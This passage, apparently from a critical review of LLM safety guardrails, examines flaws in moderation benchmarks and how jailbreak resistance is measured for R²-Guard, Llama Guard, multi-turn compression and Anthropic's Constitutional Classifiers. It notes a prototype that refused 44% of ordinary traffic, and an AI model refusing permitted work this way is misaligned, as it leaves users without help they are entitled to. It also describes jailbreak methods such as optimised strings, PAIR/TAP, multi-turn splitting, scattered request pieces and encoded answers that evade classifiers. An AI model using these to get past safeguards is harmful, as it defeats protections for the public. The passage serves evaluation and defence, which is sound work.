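Annotators also disagree, which lowers exact-match scores more than others. If each of 15 labels independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the full set is correct for only 46% of texts, and even a perfect guardrail could not score much above that. The three language models that first labelled GuardZoo failed to agree on the verdict and all the categories for 12,327 texts, or 38%, and people settled those.

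For the other 62%, the models' unanimous answer was treated as correct. Models from different companies may still share an assumption, for example that human trafficking involves children. The labels would then contain a dependence between two categories, and a guardrail with the same assumption would be scored as correct. Choi and colleagues had experts check the model-written labels in ExpGuard's test set, but only for finance. Agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. However, the experts were members of the research team and revised existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

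A guardrail may also have been trained on the test texts, or on very similar ones. GuardZoo draws on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, which many developers use for training. Mo and colleagues guarded against this by keeping two sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's test set, out of training. On those, the verdict F1 of their retrained Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 90.5 to 66.1, and its category F1 fell from 68.8 to 28.9. The texts also differ in style and content, so memorization can't explain the whole drop. But what the model had learned about 15 categories evidently depended a good deal on where the texts came from.

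The choice of threshold also affects benchmark scores. *HaloGuard 2.0* applies one decision rule to all its benchmarks and reports that choosing a threshold for each would inflate macro F1 by about three points, which is more than the gap between many rival guardrails. A guardrail with 15 categories has 15 thresholds, so the temptation to tune them for each benchmark is greater.

### A test for each kind of interaction

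A better test would use new, unpublished texts, so that no guardrail has trained on them. It would have three parts, because a guardrail can pass one part and fail another.

Logical relations are the easiest to check. Testers choose pairs in which one category falls within the other by definition, such as sexual content involving minors and sexual content. They collect texts that clearly belong to the narrow category, then count how often the guardrail flags that category and, when it does, how often it fails to flag the broad one.

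Testing for label dependence requires ambiguous texts and many readers. One suitable pair is "By tonight this will all be over" and "Tonight I'm taking us both out". For each message, 30% of readers might mark self-harm and 30% violence, but 60% would find some harm in the first and only 30% in the second. A guardrail that accounts for the dependence should score the messages near 0.6 and 0.3, while one that applies a fixed formula to accurate category scores must score them the same. With 20 readers, a true share of 60% could easily come out as 50% or 70%, so the testers would need perhaps a hundred such pairs to average out the noise. A guardrail trained only on verdicts could also pass, which would be a fair result because it would show that the verdict can be reached without the categories.

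For joint harm, researchers have already built suitable designs outside text moderation. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) tests models that read images and text. It takes 167 pairs of an image and a question that are harmful only together, and replaces the image, the question or both with something harmless. Only one of the four versions contains the harm. The same design works for the hateful sentences that OpenAI's team built from templates:

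| | Negative word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Group of people | "Women are selfish" | "Women are tall" |
| Animal | "Cats are selfish" | "Cats are tall" |

Getting all four right is still not enough. Suppose a guardrail gives "Cats are tall" a score of 0.05 and each of the two mixed sentences 0.25. If it simply adds up the evidence from single words, on the log-odds scale, "Women are selfish" gets 0.68. Every verdict is correct at a threshold of 0.5, although the guardrail knows nothing about the combination. A measure of what the combination adds is:

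I = L(both) − L(group only) − L(negative word only) + L(neither)

L is the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)). For this guardrail, the interaction I is zero. If it had scored the mixed sentences 0.10 and the hateful one 0.90, the interaction would be 3.6. The testers could show that the first guardrail misses the interaction by adding "Cats are selfish and cruel" to their test. If "cruel" counts as much as "selfish", the guardrail also gives this sentence 0.68, which is a false alarm.

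Harmless versions are also essential because, without them, a guardrail can appear to have good judgement just by flagging more. *SEAM* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer, using tasks where the harm appears only when the agent combines facts from different screens. Agents often carried out harmful tasks that they refused when the harm was explicit. The commercial models that avoided the harm did so largely by acting less, which would have looked like good judgement in a test with only harmful cases.

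The testers would also need many different combinations. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) describes a benchmark for image generators with about 20,000 prompts but only 51 pairs of concepts, few enough for a guardrail to memorize. With 200 unrelated combinations, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to detect large differences.

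Running R²-Guard on all three parts, with and without its 17 indirect rules, would show what the rules contribute. Equation (2) can produce an updated score for any category by summing the combinations that include that category instead of those that include "unsafe". Judging by the rule list, the indirect rules should reduce inclusion violations but do little for ambiguous messages or joint harm. If they also improved the verdicts on single-category texts, which have no second harm to relate, noise filtering would more likely explain their success.

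## Resistance to jailbreaks: how it is measured and improved

An attacker can disguise a harmful request by rewording it or by adding text meant only to mislead the model. A second language model can automate this by rewriting the request many times and keeping the versions that get through. The attacker can also spread the request over several turns, so that each message looks acceptable on its own. This is a form of joint harm, but it comes from combining messages rather than safety categories.

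Kang and Li expect a guardrail to resist jailbreaks better if it accounts for relationships among its safety categories. Tests of this need careful design because, as in tests for joint harm, a guardrail can score well just by flagging more content.

### What a sound test reports

Suppose guardrail B is a copy of guardrail A that adds 2 to the log-odds of every score. The scores for A are invented.

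| Prompt | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| The same prompt, disguised | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Harmless | 0.20 | 0.65 |

At a threshold of 0.5, B catches the disguised prompt and A misses it, but B also flags the harmless prompt. B ranks all texts exactly as A does, so lowering A's threshold to 0.12 would produce the same decisions. B would look more robust in a test that reported only detection rates at 0.5, even though it is no better than A at separating attacks from harmless prompts.

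A fair test sets each guardrail's threshold so that all of them wrongly flag the same share of safe prompts, then compares detection rates. Some of the safe prompts should be disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones, because otherwise a guardrail could do well by flagging anything that looks strange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds for several of their systems so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

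Measured resistance also depends on whether the attacker developed the attack against the tested guardrail or carried it over from another model. In Kang and Li's experiments, the original Llama Guard detected 82% of unaltered harmful prompts. It detected between 60% and 71% when the prompts included strings automatically optimised against other models, and 36% when the strings were optimised against Llama Guard itself.

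Another difficulty is that rewriting a prompt can remove the harmful request along with the suspicious words. Suppose an attack produces 100 prompts and 40 of them no longer ask for anything harmful. A guardrail that flags 55 of the other 60 and none of the 40 misses only five harmful prompts, but its detection rate over all 100 is 55%. Evaluators therefore have to check which prompts are still harmful before they count detections.

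In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by grading the chatbot's final output. They counted a human attacker's attempt as successful only if the answer earned at least half the marks of an unprotected model's answer. This measure also accounts for disguises that make the chatbot's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4, made by their employer Anthropic, answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that had helped attackers evade an earlier guardrail. Because this measure of attack success depends on the chatbot as well as the guardrail, it can't be compared directly with a guardrail's detection rate.

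### R²-Guard's results

Kang and Li tested R²-Guard on AdvBench, a public collection of unsafe prompts, with a threshold of 0.5 for every guardrail. The main comparison averages six attacks. Five add optimised strings to the prompt, and the sixth, AutoDAN, evolves whole prompts from a starting pool. An appendix adds PAIR and TAP, in which a language model rewrites the prompt using feedback from its target. The figures are detection rates:

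| Guardrail | No attack | Average of six attacks | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²-Guard | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.581 | 0.375 |
| Logic tensor network | 0.932 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.202 |
| Aegis-Permissive | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.298 |
| Maximum-score ensemble | 0.883 | 0.747 | 0.557 | 0.278 |
| Llama Guard | 0.824 | 0.619 | 0.491 | 0.101 |
| OpenAI | 0.645 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.061 |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 0.541 | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.056 |

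The R²-Guard row is for the full network. The clustered version scored 0.583 on PAIR and 0.369 on TAP.

According to the abstract, R²-Guard beats Llama Guard by 59.5% under attack in relative terms, which is an absolute lead of 36.8 percentage points. Nearly half of that lead, 17.6 points, exists without an attack. R²-Guard also leads the ensemble by 11.7 points without an attack and 24.0 points with one.

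The six attacks lowered R²-Guard's detection rate much less than its competitors', by 1.3 points compared with 13.6 for the ensemble. But a detection rate changes only when scores cross the threshold. If R²-Guard gave most of these prompts 0.99 before the attacks, their scores could fall a long way before any of them went undetected.

AdvBench contains no safe prompts, and Kang and Li give no false positive rate for this test. R²-Guard's direct rules can only raise the score above its starting value, so some of its advantage could come from the same general rise in scores that separates guardrails A and B. That rise probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because R²-Guard also had a higher AUPRC on ordinary datasets, and a uniform rise doesn't improve AUPRC. However, nobody measured AUPRC on the attacked prompts.

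Kang and Li say that R²-Guard's detection rate falls on PAIR and TAP but "remains much higher" than those of other models. The table doesn't support this. On PAIR, R²-Guard leads the ensemble by about 0.02 and trails both Aegis and the logic tensor network by a wide margin. The results for those two guardrails, 0.833 and 0.848, look like copying errors because they exactly match the same guardrails' averages in the main comparison. The appendix's overall averages include these results, so if they are wrong, the averages are too. On TAP, where no results look miscopied, R²-Guard leads Aegis by 0.08.

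Kang and Li point out that PAIR and TAP can make a prompt less harmful, for example by replacing a weapon with a toy, and they call for a fairer benchmark. This is a reasonable defence of the low figures, but it would apply equally to every other guardrail in the table.

The ensemble's results are also odd, because Kang and Li say that it includes Aegis, yet it detected fewer prompts than Aegis without an attack and under every attack. An ensemble that takes the highest score from its members can't detect fewer prompts than any one of them at the same threshold. The likely reason is that the ensemble and R²-Guard figures are older than the rest. Kang and Li had already reported the same numbers in July 2024, when both systems used only OpenAI's model, Llama Guard and ToxicChat-T5. The published attack results therefore probably describe a smaller R²-Guard than the one with 35 categories and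 52 rules.

### Which rules produced the extra detections?

On prompts with strings optimised against Llama Guard, the ensemble detected 68.8% and R²-Guard detected all of them. The ensemble flags a prompt if any score reaches 0.5, so every score was below 0.5 for the 31.2% it missed. R²-Guard must have detected those prompts by adding up several weak signals.

Suppose an attack has lowered the scores for self-harm/instructions, self-harm and "unsafe" to 0.40 each, and every rule has the average learned weight of 5.57. The ensemble misses the prompt, but R²-Guard catches it because the two direct rules raise the "unsafe" score from 0.40 to 0.65. Adding the indirect rule that relates the two categories, "self-harm/instructions implies self-harm", lowers the score to 0.58, but R²-Guard still flags the prompt.

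A text with no harm obeys all 17 indirect rules, so the rules penalise only combinations that contain at least one harm. When all the category scores are below 0.5 and the weights are near their learned average, these penalties make "no harm" more likely and lower the final score.

If the published equations describe the system that Kang and Li tested, the pooling of evidence can explain why R²-Guard flagged prompts that the ensemble missed, but relations among categories can't. The indirect rules might still make R²-Guard better under attack by lowering the scores of harmless prompts even more, but a test without harmless prompts can't measure that effect.

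### Kang and Li's explanation

Kang and Li attribute R²-Guard's robustness to the attacker having to lower the "unsafe" score while keeping the category scores consistent with one another under the rules. For instance, an attack that lowered the self-harm score but left the self-harm/instructions score high would produce a contradiction.

One objection is that an attacker can easily satisfy every rule by pushing all the scores towards zero. Another is that a contradiction wouldn't necessarily reveal the attack. In the earlier example of a contradiction, the inclusion rule lowered the final score from 0.92 to 0.68, which would help an attacker.

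The attacks in the experiment weren't set up for this harder task either. Four of the five sets of strings came from attacks on other models. For the fifth, Kang and Li trained a small language model to imitate R²-Guard and optimised the strings against this copy. The copy outputs only a probability of "safe" or "unsafe", with no category scores or rules, so the optimisation had only one number to lower. R²-Guard still detected 97.3% of these prompts, which shows that the attack transferred poorly from the copy but is little evidence of how R²-Guard would handle a direct attack.

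To confirm the explanation, researchers would have to attack two versions of R²-Guard directly, one with only the direct rules and one with all 52 rules. They would set both to the same false positive rate and allow the same number of attempts on each. If the explanation is right, attacks on the version with all 52 rules should take more attempts, and many of the failed ones should produce contradictory category scores. Two of the three guardrails in the smaller R²-Guard have public weights, so a strong attack on most of the system is feasible.

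### Training on attacks

A more common defence is to include disguised prompts in the training data. WildGuard's training data (2024) included both harmful and harmless disguised prompts, so that the disguise alone would not determine the label. GLiGuard (2026) also identifies the jailbreak strategy.

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence that varied training examples help. They translated, paraphrased and disguised their examples, and found that guardrails trained with more kinds of alteration generally detected more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. Their early attempts to train the chatbot itself on successful attacks worked less well. For example, training on attacks in ordinary text did not reliably help it resist attacks in computer code.

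For attacks spread over several turns, a guardrail needs to see the earlier messages, which makes every check longer and more expensive. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, tried to reduce the cost by keeping only the user's messages and joining them into one short list. He trained three guardrails on 779 conversations, about half of them unsafe, either in full or in one of three compressed formats. The test was SafeDialBench, a collection of 2,037 attacks spread over several turns. The figures are detection rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

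| Guardrail | Full conversation | List with hyphens | Numbered list | Layout like Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

The abstract highlights that compression, which cut the text by about 95%, raised Qwen3Guard's detection rate from 54.9% to 93.8%, but compression lowered the rate in the other eight comparisons. Numbering the same messages instead of putting hyphens in front of them lowered Qwen3Guard's rate from 93.8% to 33.6%. A guardrail that had learned to recognise how messages combine into a harmful request shouldn't depend so heavily on punctuation.

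The successful result needs repeating for other reasons too. Kim used different random seeds for it than for the rest of the table (seeds are the numbers that set the randomness in each training run) and didn't explain why. Qwen3Guard's detection rate on full conversations was 54.9% in all three runs, which is surprising if the seeds made any difference to the training.

SafeDialBench, as Kim used it, gives no false positive rate. On a smaller test that included 93 harmless conversations, Llama Guard 3 detected 98% of the attacks, with false positive rates of 1.1% to 2.2%. The same guardrail detected at most 24.5% of the compressed attacks on SafeDialBench, so success on one set of attacks was a poor predictor of success on another.

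Compression also discards the chatbot's replies. If a user asks for more detail on the chatbot's second suggestion, the request is unintelligible without the reply. Kim acknowledges this loss and notes that he didn't test attackers who know about the compression and write messages to exploit it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The most thorough human testing of any system discussed here has gone into Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They mainly protect against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues built the first version as follows:

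1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for instance, while acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model writes prompts and answers for each item on the list, and software produces disguised versions.
3. One classifier learns to judge prompts and another learns to judge answers.
4. The second classifier updates its score with every token the chatbot writes, and stops the answer when the score crosses a threshold.

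Step 4 means that, unlike with OpenAI's moderation model, the answer can stream to the screen while the classifier checks it.

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and estimates that 183 actively participated. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 submitted reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a product.

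A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, produced the figures that made the method look practical. Attack success fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation. The attacks were computer-generated, and the team kept some kinds of disguise out of the training data to test whether the classifiers could handle new ones. No human attackers had targeted this version, so the strongest evidence that the method resists attacks comes from a different system than the best evidence that it is practical.

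### Why the answer needs its prompt

Cunningham and colleagues tested the two-classifier design further and found attacks that exploited the separation between the classifiers. Some attacks scattered harmless-looking pieces of a request through a long prompt for the chatbot to put together. Others made the chatbot answer in a code defined in the prompt, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that received nothing else.

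Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer can miss harmful exchanges even if both are accurate, because each half can look harmless on its own. For example, the reply "the usual place, at nine" could arrange a dinner or a burglary, depending on the message before it. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the prompt, so it can recognise a code defined in the prompt. It can also detect a harmful request that was split into pieces when the chatbot starts to assemble them.

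Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying people to find attacks on each. They classed a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
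| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The two-stage system saves computing power by sending only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to its larger classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe on the chatbot's own activations, which adds almost no computation because the chatbot already produces them. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total computing overhead of about 1%.

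Few attacks succeeded. If the exchange classifier were as easy to break as the separate classifiers, there would be about a one-in-four chance that two or fewer of the 15 jailbreaks would fall in its share of the queries. Together, the three systems that read the whole exchange had 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. The rewards, questions and protected chatbots also changed between tests, so the data support the advantage of reading both texts but don't establish its size.

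Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the two-stage system's reward programme had also found none, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may have similar weaknesses that its testers missed.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* claims dramatically lower refusal rates in its abstract, and its text compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. A better comparison is with the 0.073% of traffic that the previous design refused in the paper's own table. The change of design therefore accounts for a much smaller improvement than the comparison with 0.38% suggests.

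For suspicious exchanges, the final system takes a weighted average of the log-odds from the probe and from a separate classifier. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, a combination of this kind let fewer attacks through than either part alone or a combination of two separate classifiers. The probe probably supplied different evidence, because its scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. The team chose the weights on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, though equal weights worked almost as well. Both parts score the same harm, and no rule connects one category to another.

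### One kind of harm or many

Constitutional Classifiers learn from a single label for each exchange, harmful or not. The developers use a constitution that lists several kinds of forbidden content to generate examples, but the classifiers don't return a score for each kind. The system can therefore resist attacks without explicit relations among safety categories. It may have learned some relations implicitly, since requests about chemical and biological weapons share features, but no experiment tested whether it depends on those relations.

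The exchange classifier needs to detect harm that a prompt and its answer create together. The contrast between permitted and forbidden chemistry is also a kind of relation, but it separates harmful from harmless content within one subject.

Relations among categories could be more useful against jailbreaks than in general moderation. An attacker who stops as soon as a text gets through may leave several scores just under their thresholds. Relations between categories can then change the verdict, as they did for the thesis message. This argument supports Kang and Li's position better than their own explanation does, but attacks also make scores less accurate, and R²-Guard's exclusion rules push the result in the wrong direction.

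The number of successful answers an attacker needs also depends on the type of harm. Building a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs reliable answers to a series of questions. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each step is independent. With a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. A single hateful message or set of instructions for self-harm can do damage, and if 5% of attempts get through, getting one takes 20 attempts on average. A defence that prevents universal jailbreaks could still be too weak for these categories.

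The narrow domain may be easier to defend. *Poly-Guard* found that attacks work less well on severe harms than on lesser ones. Few ordinary conversations resemble weapons chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues report that false refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry than on general traffic. Much more harmless text, such as news reports, novels and jokes, resembles hate, harassment or violence, so a low threshold would cause more false refusals in those categories.

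A developer could build a separate classifier for each category. If thirteen classifiers each refused 0.05% of traffic, together they would refuse at most 0.65%, which might be tolerable. But reaching 0.05% could be much harder for harassment than for weapons, and few companies could pay people to spend thousands of hours attempting jailbreaks in every category.

Among tests of recent guardrails for general harms, Kim's come closest to checking whether they need written rules linking the categories. His version of SafeDialBench covers violence, fraud, illegal activities, hate and harassment, sexual content and self-harm. Nemotron Safety Guard detected 99.0% of its attacks after ordinary training on full conversations, without any such rules. This would be strong evidence that general moderation doesn't need them either, but without a false positive rate, we can't tell whether the guardrail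 is robust or flags nearly everything.
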